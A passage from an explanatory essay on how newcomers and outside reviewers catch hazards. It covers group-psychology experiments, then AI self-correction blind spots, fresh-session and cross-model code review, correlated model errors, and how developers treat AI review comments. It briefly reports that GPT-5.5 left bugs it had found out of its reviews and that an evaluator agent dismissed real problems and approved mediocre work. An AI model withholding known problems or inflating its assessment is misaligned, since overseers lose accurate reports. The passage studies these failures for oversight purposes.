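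Liljenquist's explanation in BYU News is that agreeing with an outsider can be socially threatening for an existing member. Suppose three friends are discussing a problem, one disagrees with the other two, and a stranger arrives and takes his side. Agreeing with the stranger puts his ties with his friends at risk, so he has a strong reason to show that the disagreement is about the evidence and not about loyalty, and the group examines the differing opinions more thoroughly.

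Group members can comfortably agree with a newcomer from their own society, and nobody has to explain anything. *The Pain is Worth the Gain*, apparently an earlier version of the same research, reports that members who sided with such a newcomer felt supported but performed worse than members who didn't. Those who sided with an outsider felt less supported but performed well.

Phlegar's newcomers differed from their teammates only in having missed a five-minute chat, so agreeing with one of them would not have threatened anybody's friendships. Phlegar's task also depended on facts that the newcomer had to supply, whereas the gains in Phillips's experiment came from existing members thinking harder. The two results are therefore compatible, since an outsider can make insiders reconsider what they already know and still fail to get her own information across.

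How much a newcomer's objection helps safety depends a lot on whether some insider already has doubts. At Bristol, several anaesthetists had worries before or alongside Bolsin, and an outsider who agreed with them might have made them state their reasons. If everyone in the stockroom thinks the boxes are fine, nobody is in the awkward position Liljenquist describes, and the newcomer has to win the argument by herself. Lone dissenters face the same difficulty in March's model.

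All of Phillips's groups received a newcomer, so the experiment doesn't show that adding one is better than adding nobody. *How Do Socially Distinctive Newcomers Fare*, a field experiment in schools, did include a control group. Some schools received new staff with the same educational background as the existing team, and others received staff with a different one. Both kinds of newcomer led teams to reflect more on how they worked. But the existing staff were less accepting of newcomers with a different background and considered them less competent.

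A team that explains its routine to a newcomer may notice for the first time how odd it is, and this reflection could expose a hazard even if the newcomer says nothing. The team may still not change the routine, and a newcomer whom colleagues consider less competent is badly placed to press for a change.

### When groups adopt a newcomer's better method

Floor Rink, Aimée Kane and colleagues (2013) reviewed 50 years of research and concluded that groups seldom use what newcomers know. Kane and Rink (2016), in *When and how groups utilize dissenting newcomer knowledge*, list the known exceptions. Groups are more open to a newcomer's knowledge when they have been performing badly, when they expect less of themselves or care less about the task, or when anyone can see that the newcomer's way is better.

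Unsafe workplaces often meet none of these conditions. A crew that has worked without a machine guard for ten years and never had an injury thinks it is performing well, and fitting the guard slows the work. The guard's benefit is fewer accidents, which nobody can demonstrate quickly.

Kane, Linda Argote and John Levine (2005) studied a routine whose benefits were easier to see. Small groups folded paper boats on a production line, and then a member of another group joined them with a routine that was better or worse than theirs. Some groups shared an identity with the newcomer as parts of one larger team, and others did not. Groups were more likely to adopt a better routine when the newcomer shared their identity. Groups that did not share an identity with the newcomer rarely adopted the newcomer's routine, even when it was better.

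This suggests that a hospital might get more out of a doctor's outside experience by first making her feel, and look, like part of the same team. A company could also move people between its own sites, so that they arrive with different habits but the same employer, though those sites may share the same blind spots. A group folding paper boats can find out within minutes whether a new routine works, because the boats are quick to fold and easy to count.

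The way newcomers speak can affect how much they seem to belong. In *How newcomers influence group utilization of their knowledge*, Kane and Rink (2015) reported two experiments in which a newcomer proposed a better way of working. Groups accepted the newcomer more readily, and were more willing to use the idea, when she said "we" rather than "I" and "you". In the stockroom, the first form would be "Could we keep our exit clear?" and the second "You shouldn't put boxes there." Most newcomers use the second form because they don't yet feel entitled to say "we".

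Kane and Rink then asked whether this matters for someone who will soon leave. In the first experiment, 118 American students imagined working in a project group at a company that develops medical devices. A newcomer joined the group either permanently or temporarily, and within a few days suggested doing things differently. The suggestion used "we" for half of the students and "I" and "you" for the other half. A second experiment tested the same idea with groups working on a task.

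Saying "we" increased groups' acceptance of permanent newcomers, and acceptance made the groups more willing to use their knowledge. Saying "we" did not help temporary newcomers, and acceptance did not affect whether groups used their knowledge. Kane and Rink's explanation is that a group wonders whether a permanent newcomer will fit in, but doesn't need to wonder this about someone who will soon leave. They cite an earlier experiment by Rink and Naomi Ellemers (2009), in which groups used temporary newcomers' knowledge without accepting them as full members.

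A visiting specialist or a nurse on a short contract might therefore get a fairer hearing than a permanent recruit with the same concern. Hospitals would do well to ask such people, before they leave, what they have noticed. But a temporary worker has less chance to check that anyone has acted, and Bolsin's years of effort at Bristol show how long action can take.

Changing the way newcomers speak puts the burden on the people with the least power. A large online marketplace where members share bargains tried to change the listeners instead, by reminding members to be considerate towards newcomers. HKUST reports that newcomers' posts then received more comments, with a friendlier tone, and that newcomers were more likely to post again. This was a natural experiment, meaning that researchers studied a change the platform had made for its own reasons. If a similar reminder worked in a hospital,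 it could keep a new nurse from giving up on raising concerns after her first was badly received.

The reminder was meant to make members attribute a newcomer's poor post to inexperience rather than a lack of ability. This is kind to a newcomer who is wrong, but it makes the reminder less suitable for safety, because it also gives colleagues a polite way to dismiss a newcomer who is right about a hazard. A safer reminder would ask colleagues to check what a newcomer has reported before they attribute it to inexperience.

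### An induction that stresses individuality

Employers can also try to keep newcomers from losing their outside perspective. *Breaking Them In or Eliciting Their Best?* (Daniel Cable, Francesca Gino and Bradley Staats, 2013) describes a field experiment at Wipro, an Indian company whose staff handle customer enquiries for other firms. Some new employees had an induction session about their own strengths and how to use them at work. They thought about when they were at their best, described this when introducing themselves to one another, and received a sweatshirt and badge with their own name. Another group heard why they should be proud of Wipro and received clothing with the company's name. The rest had the usual induction, which focused on skills.

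Six months later, employees who had attended the session about individual strengths were less likely to have left than those in the other two groups, and their customers were more satisfied. In a laboratory follow-up at an American university, people doing a temporary job also worked better and were less likely to quit after a similar induction. The researchers attribute the effect to people feeling able to be themselves.

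These results contradict one objection to slow socialization, that newcomers will perform badly unless the organization quickly makes them conform. The session took little time, and customers were better off. In March's model, too, an organization benefits when recruits stay but don't adopt all its beliefs at once.

But the experiment didn't measure whether anyone noticed, reported or fixed more problems. Knowing that you are patient with angry callers doesn't help you see that a procedure is dangerous. Employees who feel appreciated may also grow fonder of the company and less critical of it. People may have stayed because the session was pleasant, without keeping an outsider's view. To test the effect on safety, researchers would have to run both kinds of induction in a plant or hospital, then count the hazards each group reported over the following months and check which were real.

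### Real and assigned dissent

Some organizations appoint a devil's advocate to argue against whatever the group prefers, rather than waiting for a newcomer to object. A manager can assign the role to anyone, including an AI system, and colleagues can't easily call someone a troublemaker for doing what the manager asked.

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubted that assigned dissent works as well as authentic dissent. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers compared groups in which one member truly held a minority view with groups in which a member argued that view as a devil's advocate. The other members either didn't know what the devil's advocate really thought, knew that she believed what she was arguing, or knew that she didn't. Groups with an authentic dissenter came up with more and better solutions than groups with any of the three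 kinds of devil's advocate.

The version in which the devil's advocate believed her own argument is the most surprising. She held the same opinion as the authentic dissenter and everybody knew it, but asking her to play a part still seems to have weakened the effect of her dissent. Perhaps people stop trying to understand why someone disagrees once they can attribute the disagreement to an assigned role. An authentic dissenter also takes a visible risk by standing alone, which gives the others a reason to wonder whether she might be right.

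Assigned dissent may even strengthen the group's confidence in its original view. In a companion study, *Improving Decision Making by Means of Dissent* (2001), Nemeth and colleagues found that a devil's advocate led people to think of more arguments for the position they already held. A team may then believe it has tested its plan because it listened to a devil's advocate.

Nemeth's experiments measured how people think, including how many ideas they have, but not whether they act on a warning. An authentic dissenter can improve a group's reasoning and still lose the argument. She may also suffer for it afterwards, which a short laboratory session doesn't capture. An assigned role might therefore be worthwhile even if each objection carries less weight. An official role might lead the newcomer in the earlier worked example to raise 90% of the hazards she noticed instead of 30%. She would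 then get more of them fixed as long as colleagues acted on more than 10% of what she raised.

A manager can also require people to look for problems without telling them what to conclude. A restaurant inspector must report what she finds, but when she objects to something, she means it. The French emergency doctors who cross-checked each other's patients likewise had to comment but didn't have to disagree. Asking new employees to write down what puzzles them would also draw out objections they actually hold, and would work especially well if a named manager had to answer each item.

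## Tests on AI models: can an agent be kept an outsider on purpose?

A new employee gets used to a workplace whether or not her manager wants her to, but anyone can restart an AI model with no memory of its earlier work, as often as they like. Experiments suggest that this helps, but only to a limited extent. Many models correct an error more readily when it seems to come from someone else. In one experiment, a second review of a piece of work went better in a new session than in the old one, but a single review was not clearly better in a new session. A new session still runs the same trained model, with the same gaps in its knowledge.

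### What makes an agent an insider

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, such as reading files, writing a program and running it. Suppose a company asks an agent for a program that counts working days, and the agent writes one that skips Sundays but counts Saturdays. If the company then asks in the same conversation whether the program is correct, the agent has the program in front of it, along with its own reasoning about how to write it and perhaps its own statement that the job is done.

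A model's context is all the input it has when it answers. Several parts of the context can make an agent an insider, and a new session removes only some of them.

| Part of the context | Does a new session remove it? |
|---|---|
| Conversation history, including files the agent has read | Yes |
| Stored notes and summaries of earlier work | Only if nobody passes them on |
| Project instruction files with the team's rules | No, if the agent loads them automatically |
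| Examples of past work that show what the team accepts | Only if they aren't part of the standing instructions |

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, reads a file called CLAUDE.md at the start of every conversation. In its guide to the agent, Anthropic recommends using this file for commands, code style and workflow rules. OpenAI's *Codex code review in GitHub* describes a similar file, AGENTS.md, that guides the company's AI reviewer. With these files, an agent doesn't have to learn the project again in each session. But if someone adds the line "ignore warnings from the old login check", every new session starts with that exception in place. A human newcomer might take weeks to learn which warnings her colleagues ignore, while the agent gets this information before it has seen any code.

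A new session also can't change what the model learned in training. If training left the model with a false belief about how a piece of software works, that belief will be present in every session.

### Errors in a model's own reply

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) compared how models handle the same error in the user's message and in their own reply. For the second case, Tsui wrote the error into the model's reply and let the model continue. The simplest errors were as obvious as answering 1 + 1 with 3, while others were mistakes in longer mathematical solutions. A model that corrects the error in the user's message evidently has the information needed to correct it in its own reply.

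Tsui calls the gap between the two the self-correction blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − (share of right final answers when the error is in the model's reply ÷ share when the same error is in the user's message).

For example, if a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time after the user's error and 28% of the time after its own, its blind spot is 1 − 0.28/0.80 = 65%. The average for 14 open models was 64.5%, so they failed to fix almost two-thirds of the errors they could fix when the same errors came from the user. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from 2025, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

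Habituation can't explain this, because the error appears only once in either version. The difference is more like the one between someone who made a decision and someone who had no part in it. But Tsui traces it to the training examples, an explanation that doesn't require any wish to defend a decision. People who write and rate these examples prefer polished answers, so the examples seldom include a reply that stops and corrects itself.

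Two results support this explanation. Training a small model on 5,306 examples that included self-corrections reduced its blind spot by 76.0%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average without any training, so for this weakness, interrupting the model works almost as well as bringing in an outsider.

Because Tsui planted the errors, the 64.5% doesn't show how often models overlook their own mistakes in ordinary use. Tsui also collected mistakes that models had made themselves and left uncorrected. When the same mistakes came from a user, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8% of them. Presenting a model's work as somebody else's would therefore catch perhaps a similar share of the mistakes it had missed. The model may not know enough to recognize many of the others.

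### Whether reasoning models still have the blind spot

Tsui found a small blind spot or none in reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before they answer. On one set of school mathematics problems, a reasoning model reached the right answer 91.6% of the time when the error was in its own reply and 88.9% of the time when it was in the user's message, which makes its blind spot about −3%. The training data for reasoning models contain many more self-corrections, which fits Tsui's explanation.

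Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, used a stricter measure. They put a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into an agent's own reasoning and asked the agent to audit its work. In other versions, they also repeated the claim word for word under a label that made it seem to come from a user, a calculator or a stored memory. The agent succeeded only if it explicitly identified the claim as wrong. These are the results for arithmetic problems, with 30 problems per model:

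| Model | Claim only in its own reasoning | Claim repeated under the best outside label |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 17% | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53% | 93% |
| Qwen3-30B (reasoning) | 53% | 83% |
| gpt-oss-20B (reasoning) | 77% | 93% |

The last column somewhat overstates the improvement, because it uses the best label for each model. The improvement for gpt-oss-20B was not statistically significant. In a smaller check, another reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, identified every wrong claim under every label. For Qwen3-30B, only the memory label made a significant difference.

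Chen and colleagues noticed that agents often calculated the right final answer without mentioning the wrong claim. The outside label mainly changed what they reported. This matters in a review because readers can only act on errors the reviewer points out. Telling an agent to distrust itself worked less well. When the researchers warned Qwen2.5-72B that its previous thoughts might contain errors, it flagged the wrong claim in 3% of cases, compared with 17% after a plain request for an audit.

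The outside label also stopped protecting the agent if the instructions said to trust the source. Qwen2.5-72B normally accepted a false claim from its stored memory 3% of the time. This rose to 70% when one sentence instructed it to treat the memory as true and not verify it. A team that describes its project notes as authoritative may therefore lose much of the benefit of starting a new session.

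*RiddleBench* (2025) gives a less favourable result for reasoning models. The reasoning model QwQ 32B recognized flaws in 17.3% of its own faulty solutions to riddles and in 44.1% of another model's. But its own faulty solutions were for riddles it had failed to solve, and it may have been unable to solve them on a second look. The other model's mistakes could have been on riddles that QwQ found easier.

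Training models to reason seems to have closed most of the gap for planted errors in short problems. The models in these three studies date from 2025 or earlier, and none of the tests involved reviewing a long piece of work.

### Reviewing in a new session

In fresh-context review, an AI model checks a piece of work in a new session that does not contain the conversation that produced it. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this on ten programs, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts written by Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Each contained five planted errors, 150 in total. For example, one program counted Saturdays as working days, and one script credited the wrong company with an invention. The same model reviewed each piece three times under each of four conditions.

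Song scored the reviews on three measures. Precision is the share of a reviewer's findings that are right. Recall is the share of the planted errors that the reviewer finds. A reviewer that flagged every line would have perfect recall and terrible precision, so researchers often combine the two in a single score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

| Type of review | F1 | Precision | Recall | Findings per piece | Right | Wrong |
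|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New session, work only | 28.6% | 31.5% | 27.1% | 4.5 | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| Same session, one review | 27.1% | 26.2% | 28.3% | 5.6 | 1.4 | 4.2 |
| New session, work and original request | 23.8% | 27.4% | 21.8% | 4.3 | 1.1 | 3.2 |
| Same session, second review | 21.7% | 21.0% | 22.7% | 5.5 | 1.1 | 4.4 |

Song calculated F1 for each review and then took the average, so the F1 scores don't follow exactly from the other columns.

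A review in a new session was significantly better than a second review in the old one (p = 0.004), but not significantly better than a single review there (p = 0.26). A second review is therefore probably better done in a new session, but the data do not show that a new session helps when only one review is planned.

These figures come from a corrected version of the paper. The first version claimed that the new session had a clear advantage over the single same-session review too. Song later checked the records and found that, in one of that review's three runs, 92% of the descriptions of findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files. Song couldn't confirm that they were the model's own findings and excluded the run. It had the lowest score of the three, at 19.4%, and keeping it would have made the new session's advantage statistically significant.

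The results also varied a lot between runs. The new session scored 37.2% in the first run, then 25.0% and 23.7%, and it ranked first only in the first run. Differences in language also complicate the comparison. The pieces were in Korean, and the model tended to review them in Korean in the same session but often in English in a new one. English might have helped the model reason, but Song's scoring program partly matched keywords against Korean descriptions, so it may have given the English reviews too little credit.

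Song had also used new sessions to review a draft of the paper. One session found 15 errors, including inconsistent numbers. Another found invented or incorrect author names in 7 of the 15 references, which the first session had missed. Even so, the first released version included the false claim that the four kinds of review ranked in the same order in all three runs.

### What a review costs the reader

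A typical new-session review gives a person 4.5 findings to check, of which 1.4 are right and 3.1 are wrong. If each takes ten minutes to check, she spends 45 minutes in total, or about 32 minutes per real error. With a single same-session review, she finds the same number of real errors but spends 56 minutes, or 40 minutes per error. In both cases, 3.6 of the five planted errors remain. The true time per real error may be lower, because Song counted every finding that didn't match a planted error as wrong, including any real faults that nobody had planted.

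OpenAI's developers weigh these costs when they decide how readily their code reviewer should comment. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, aim for findings that maximize

(chance it is right × cost saved) − cost of checking − (chance it is wrong × cost of a false alarm).

At Song's precision, about 31% of findings are real errors. Suppose checking a finding takes ten minutes, and a false alarm does further harm equivalent to five minutes' work because people start to trust the reviewer less. A finding is then worth reporting if a real error of that kind would waste more than (10 + 0.69 × 5) ÷ 0.31 ≈ 43 minutes of work. Counting Saturdays as working days could easily waste more than that, but a typing error in a comment would not.

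Trębacz and colleagues chose to let their reviewer miss some bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because developers bypass a tool that is slow or noisy. This makes sense for everyday software. But when a missed hazard could kill someone, catching it prevents much more harm, so the same formula favours reporting findings even when they are more likely to be wrong.

### Using a different model

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, October 2026) reported a follow-up with the same 30 pieces of work and three more reviewers. The new reviewers were OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and two Google models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash.

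Two reviews in new sessions by Claude, the model that had produced the work, together found 64 of the 150 planted errors (42.7%). One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 (56.7%), a statistically significant gain of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6.7 to 22.0). Other combinations of runs found fewer errors, as few as 44.7% for mixed pairs and 30.0% for pairs of Claude reviews.

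The mixed pair may have done better because the two models differ, or because GPT-5.4 is a better reviewer. To test this, Song compared the mixed pair with two GPT-5.4 reviews on the 29 pieces where no session had failed. The mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the GPT-5.4 pair found 76. The difference was not significant, so the experiment does not show which explanation is right. Using a different model was not enough by itself to improve a review, since a single review by Gemini 2.5 Flash had an F1 of 24.0%, compared with 28.6% for Claude in a new session. There is also a small risk that GPT-5.4 had an unfair advantage, because it could read files in its working folder and Song has no record of which folder that was. However, none of its findings referred to the answer key.

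The overlap between reviewers is more informative about fresh eyes. In the main comparison, Claude and GPT-5.4 both found 35 of the errors, Claude alone found 21, GPT-5.4 alone found 29, and neither found the remaining 65. Their overlap, meaning the errors both found as a share of those either found, was 35 ÷ 85 = 41%. Song also calculated averages across runs:

| Pair of reviews | Average overlap |
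|---|---|
| Claude in a new session and Claude in the original session | 60% |
| Claude in two new sessions | 52% |
| Claude in a new session and GPT-5.4 | 46% |
| Claude in a new session and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37% |

Starting a new session did not noticeably change which errors Claude found, but different models overlapped less in the errors they found. As in March's model, a reviewer adds most when its knowledge doesn't duplicate what is already there. However, overlap can also be low because one reviewer finds few errors, which may partly explain the figure for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

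In *Models are worse at reviewing their own code*, Caridad (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each review 500 pull requests (proposed changes to software) written by Claude Code and 500 written by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Each model found about 60 to 62% of the serious bugs in the other's code, but about 50 to 54% in its own. Testing both models on both sets helps to separate the effect of using a different model from that of using a more capable one, because a model that was simply the better reviewer should have done better on both sets.

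Caridad works for Greptile, which sells AI code review and has built a feature that sends code to a different model from the one that wrote it, so the company has an interest in this result. The coding agents may also have fixed the bugs they could recognize before submitting their work, leaving mainly those they couldn't. In that case, the gap would be weak evidence of how well a model can find its own kind of bug in general, but a different reviewer would still be useful.

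Caridad also found that GPT-5.5 sometimes left bugs it had identified out of its reviews. In one case, it recognized in its reasoning that parts of a program could block each other, but left this out of the review. OpenAI's standard instructions had told it to report only a narrow range of problems, and it reported more bugs when Caridad asked for about seven to ten comments. An AI reviewer has no career to protect, but its instructions can still lead it to withhold concerns.

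### Errors that models share

A second model can't correct a mistake that it has also learned. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. Shared errors were more common between models from the same company, and between more accurate models even when they came from different companies. A team that pairs the two best models available may therefore get less of an outsider's view than it expects.

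Shared mistakes affect how models judge one another. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, it overrated those less accurate than itself because it marked the mistakes it shared with them as correct.

Song's figures fit this. Claude found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. If they had found errors independently, together they would have found about 64%, but they found 56.7%. Some errors are probably hard for any reviewer, whatever its training, so shared false beliefs may not be the only reason for the overlap.

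More recent evidence suggests that the problem persists and that adding models doesn't necessarily solve it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Yet on 98.4% of questions, at least one model had the right answer. A vote discards a correct answer that only one or two models give, much as March's code ignores a lone member who is right about the fire exit. In a safety review, checking each model's objections separately would be better, though it would give the reader more false alarms.

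In practice, when AI reviews AI-written code, the only AI reviewer is usually the product that wrote it. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) covers 248,641 AI-written pull requests on GitHub that received at least one AI review. About 84% had a review by the same product that wrote the code, and 18% had one by a different product (some had both). Different products can run on the same underlying model, so the share reviewed by a different model may be smaller than 18%.

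### Ways to keep an outsider's view, and what they cost

Anthropic's guide to Claude Code recommends having a separate agent review a change in a fresh context. This reviewer sees the changed lines and the criteria for judging them, but not the reasoning behind the change. The guide warns that a reviewer told to find gaps will usually report some even if the work is sound. Anthropic therefore suggests asking only for problems that affect correctness or the stated requirements.

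A separate agent isn't automatically a strict reviewer. In a March 2026 engineering post about building complete applications, an engineer at Anthropic describes agents that confidently praised their own mediocre work. A separate evaluating agent was also too generous at first. It would find real problems, then talk itself into dismissing them and approve the work. The engineer repeatedly read its logs, looked for judgements he disagreed with and rewrote its instructions. This was easier than making the agent that did the work critical of itself, but the evaluator also came to share the engineer's standards, including any that were wrong.

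It is harder to decide how much background to give a reviewer. Song's results are weak evidence that less can be better. Claude scored 28.6% when it saw only the work and 23.8% when it also saw the original request, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). Without the request, GPT-5.4 scored about the same and the two Gemini models scored two or three points higher, but Song did not test whether those gains could be due to chance.

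At OpenAI, by contrast, Trębacz and colleagues found that a reviewer that could see the whole codebase and run the code caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms than one that saw only the changed lines. A fictional example in an Anthropic course shows why. A program requests data from another system every time it redraws a panel. The changed lines look fine on their own, and the reviewer flags the problem only because it has read the project's plan. The plan requires the program to store the data, because the other system can handle only 50 requests a second.

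These findings may be compatible, because they concern different kinds of background. The limit of 50 requests a second is a fact about the system, and a reviewer who doesn't know it is like the anaesthetist who didn't know that the drainage tube had already stretched. The writing agent's explanation of why its solution is good enough is a conclusion, which a reviewer may adopt without checking. A sensible arrangement would be to give the reviewer the code, the plan and the known limits, but not the writer's reasoning. None of these experiments compared that arrangement directly with the alternatives.

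Another option is an external standard, such as a test the program must pass or a list of requirements written before the work began. If a test checks that Saturday is a day off, a program that treats it as a workday will fail, however convincing the agent's reasoning seems. In Anthropic's application project, the evaluator clicked through the running program like a user and failed the work if it scored below a fixed threshold on any criterion. But the evaluator had already taken part in an earlier decision, because it had negotiated with the writing agent what counted as finished. A standard can also miss a hazard that nobody anticipated, or impose a general rule that doesn't suit the project.

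The last option is to replace the working agent from time to time. Anthropic's engineer distinguishes a reset, in which a new agent starts from a handover note, from compaction, in which the same agent continues with a summary of its conversation. The resets were meant to keep long tasks on course, not to help agents notice hazards, so the project doesn't show how often an agent needs replacing to keep noticing them as a newcomer would. Each replacement also loses knowledge. Osmani's *Long-running Agents* quotes Anthropic's comparison with software engineers working in shifts, each arriving with "no memory of what happened on the previous shift". A thorough handover note reduces that loss, but it can also pass on the old agent's mistaken conclusions, as when one doctor hands over an uncertain diagnosis to another as fact.

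| Choice | What it removes | What it leaves | Price in local knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| New session | The conversation and earlier reasoning | Instruction files and what the model learned in training | The reviewer may not know why someone made an unusual choice |
| Withheld background | The writer's explanations, and sometimes the request | What the model learned in training | The reviewer can miss conflicts with the plan or with other parts of the system |
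| Different model | Some gaps left by training | Errors that models share, and any common instruction files | The reviewer may not know the tools the writer used |
| External standard | The agent's own view of what is good enough | Hazards the standard doesn't cover | A general rule may not suit the project |
| Periodic replacement | The working agent's accumulated history | Training and whatever is in the handover note | Each new agent has to relearn the project |

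Song's follow-up estimates the size of one of these drawbacks. About 9% of the false alarms raised by the other companies' models seemed to come from the reviewer's own training. Most of these were claims that a feature or tool of Claude's did not exist. The figure is approximate because the classification relied on keywords. The mistake resembles that of an experienced hire who assumes that anything her last employer didn't use must be wrong.

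The best reviewer may also depend on the type of work. In Song's follow-up, Claude reviewing its own programs in a new session had the highest F1 on code, at 40.7%. On the tutorials, every review by another company's model did better than every Claude review. Song did not test these differences for significance, and Caridad's results for code suggest the opposite.

Separate reviewers also cost money. Anthropic's full system, with separate agents to plan, write and evaluate, cost over 20 times as much as a single agent when both built a tool for making video games. The single agent's version had a broken play mode, while the larger system's mostly worked. With a newer model, the engineer found that the evaluator still helped on tasks at the edge of what the writing agent could do, but was an unnecessary expense on easier ones. A team can't always tell in advance which tasks are easy. Counting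 working days, for example, might have seemed easy.

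## Field data and experiments: do people act on what AI reviewers say?

An AI reviewer's warning improves safety only if someone acts on it. In open-source software projects, developers adopted about one in six of the code changes that AI agents suggested, compared with more than half of those that people suggested. In a laboratory experiment, an AI that argued against the majority made discussions more satisfying, but the groups still mostly did what their senior members wanted. These results don't prove that people are wrong to disregard AI reviewers, because many of the warnings are mistaken.

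### Code review in 300 projects

On GitHub, a website where developers share code, reviewers comment on particular lines of a proposed change before the project accepts it. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 278,790 conversations that began with such comments, from 300 open-source projects between 2022 and November 2025. AI agents started 56% of them.

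A reviewer can also write replacement code for the author to accept. The researchers counted the suggestion as adopted if the author later changed the same line to something closer to the suggested code than to the original and the project kept the change. The last two rows below follow from the first two.

| | Human reviewers | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Code suggestions | 25,673 | 88,011 |
| Share adopted | 56.5% | 16.6% |
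| Number adopted | About 14,500 | About 14,600 |
| Number not adopted | About 11,200 | About 73,400 |

AI agents therefore contributed about as many adopted changes as human reviewers, but developers had to deal with more than six times as many AI suggestions that they didn't adopt. Human reviewers were also more selective, including replacement code in 21% of the conversations they started, compared with 57% for AI agents.

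Between 85% and 87% of the reviews that AI agents started ended after the agent's first comment. Developers may still have acted on some of these comments, since they can fix the code without replying. When AI agents reviewed code written by humans, a related change directly followed the agent's first comment in 24.5% of conversations. Once a person had replied to the agent, the next step was a related change in 19.1% of cases, and after another exchange, in 7.2%. Perhaps people who accept a comment make the change without replying, and many of those who reply are explaining why they won't.

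To find out why developers turned down AI suggestions, Zhong and colleagues randomly sampled 383 that had received a reply but had not been adopted.

| Reason | Share |
|---|---|
| The suggestion was wrong or would have broken the code | 28.7% |
| The developer fixed the problem in another way | 24.0% |
| The change was unnecessary, or someone had already made it | 16.4% |
| The developer said the problem was fixed, but the researchers found no matching change | 11.2% |
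| The developer preferred a different style or design | 10.2% |
| The developer put it off until later | About 8.5% |
| Unclear | 1.0% |

In almost a quarter of these cases, the developer accepted the concern and rejected only the proposed fix. For safety purposes, those concerns were heeded, so the adoption rate understates how often AI reviewers have an effect. In another 45%, the developer judged the suggestion wrong or unnecessary. The sample doesn't cover suggestions that nobody answered, which may be the ones nobody read.

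The adopted AI suggestions made programs slightly longer and more complicated. On average, they added 0.24 lines of code each, compared with 0.09 for adopted human suggestions. Cyclomatic complexity, a count of the independent paths through a program, rose by an average of 0.044 after an AI suggestion and fell by 0.063 after a human one. Zhong and colleagues warn that such changes could make code harder to maintain. But inserting a missing safety check usually adds both a line and a path, and the measurements did not cover security flaws or proneness to faults. Results also differed between products. Adopted suggestions from Greptile, whose own study of AI reviewers appeared in the last section, reduced complexity by almost one path on average.

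### Sound judgement or deafness

Developers who reject five in six suggestions could be judging them well or barely looking at them. In a hypothetical example, an AI reviewer makes 100 suggestions, 20 of which are right, and two teams each adopt 17.

| | Right suggestions adopted | Wrong suggestions adopted | Right suggestions missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team that checks each one | 16 | 1 | 4 |
| Team that picks almost at random | 3 | 14 | 17 |

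Both teams have the same adoption rate, but the first is using the reviewer well and the second would be better off without it. To tell them apart, researchers need to know how often a team adopts correct suggestions and how often it adopts incorrect ones. When Song tested fresh-context review, only about 31% of the AI's findings matched a planted error, so a team with a reviewer like that should reject most of what it reports.

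The lower adoption rate for AI suggestions is therefore weak evidence of prejudice against them. Human reviewers often know the project's conventions and recent changes, and their suggestions that passed on such knowledge had the highest adoption rate of all, at 75.8%. Human reviewers may also be able to block a change, which gives its author a reason to comply even on minor points.

Less reassuringly, developers adopted 16.7% of the AI suggestions about defects and 16.8% of those about style and structure. Careful readers might be expected to adopt more of the suggestions about defects. The similar rates could still reflect good judgement if the agents were wrong more often about defects than about style and structure, which the study did not measure.

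Suggestions without replies are the largest gap in the evidence. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) studied 54,713 comments by three AI reviewers in 341 Python projects. Of the 15,652 comments that remained unresolved, only 1,056 (about 7%) had received any reply, and nobody wrote down a reason for the rest. In the 470 discussions the researchers read closely, the most common explanations were that the suggestion was incorrect or that the developers had made the design choice on purpose.

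A better study would have specialists judge whether each concern was real, without knowing who had raised it or what the developers did. It would also record whether anyone opened the comment, and follow the code long enough to see whether the fault caused trouble. To test for prejudice, researchers could show developers the same comment under a human's or an AI's name, chosen at random, much as Hornsey's team did with newcomers and veterans.

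### Closing a comment and fixing the problem

Other studies give much higher figures than 16.6%, mainly because they count different things. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026) lists several measures, including whether the code changed afterwards, how long a comment took to close and how developers responded. It cites an estimate that developers at Google resolved about 40% of the comments from AutoCommenter, a tool that checks code against the company's written rules. *BitsAI-CR* (2025) describes a reviewer with more than 12,000 weekly users at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. The paper uses an "outdated rate", the share of comments whose lines of code later changed. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) reports that developers at one company accepted almost three-quarters of an AI reviewer's comments.

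| Study or tool | What counts as success | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | The project kept code close to the suggestion | 16.6% |
| *BitsAI-CR*, code in the language Go | The lines under the comment changed | 26.7% |
| Google's AutoCommenter | Developers resolved the comment | About 40% |
| Cynthia and colleagues | Somebody marked the comment as resolved | About 71% |
| *Automated Code Review In Practice* | Developers accepted the comment | 73.8% |

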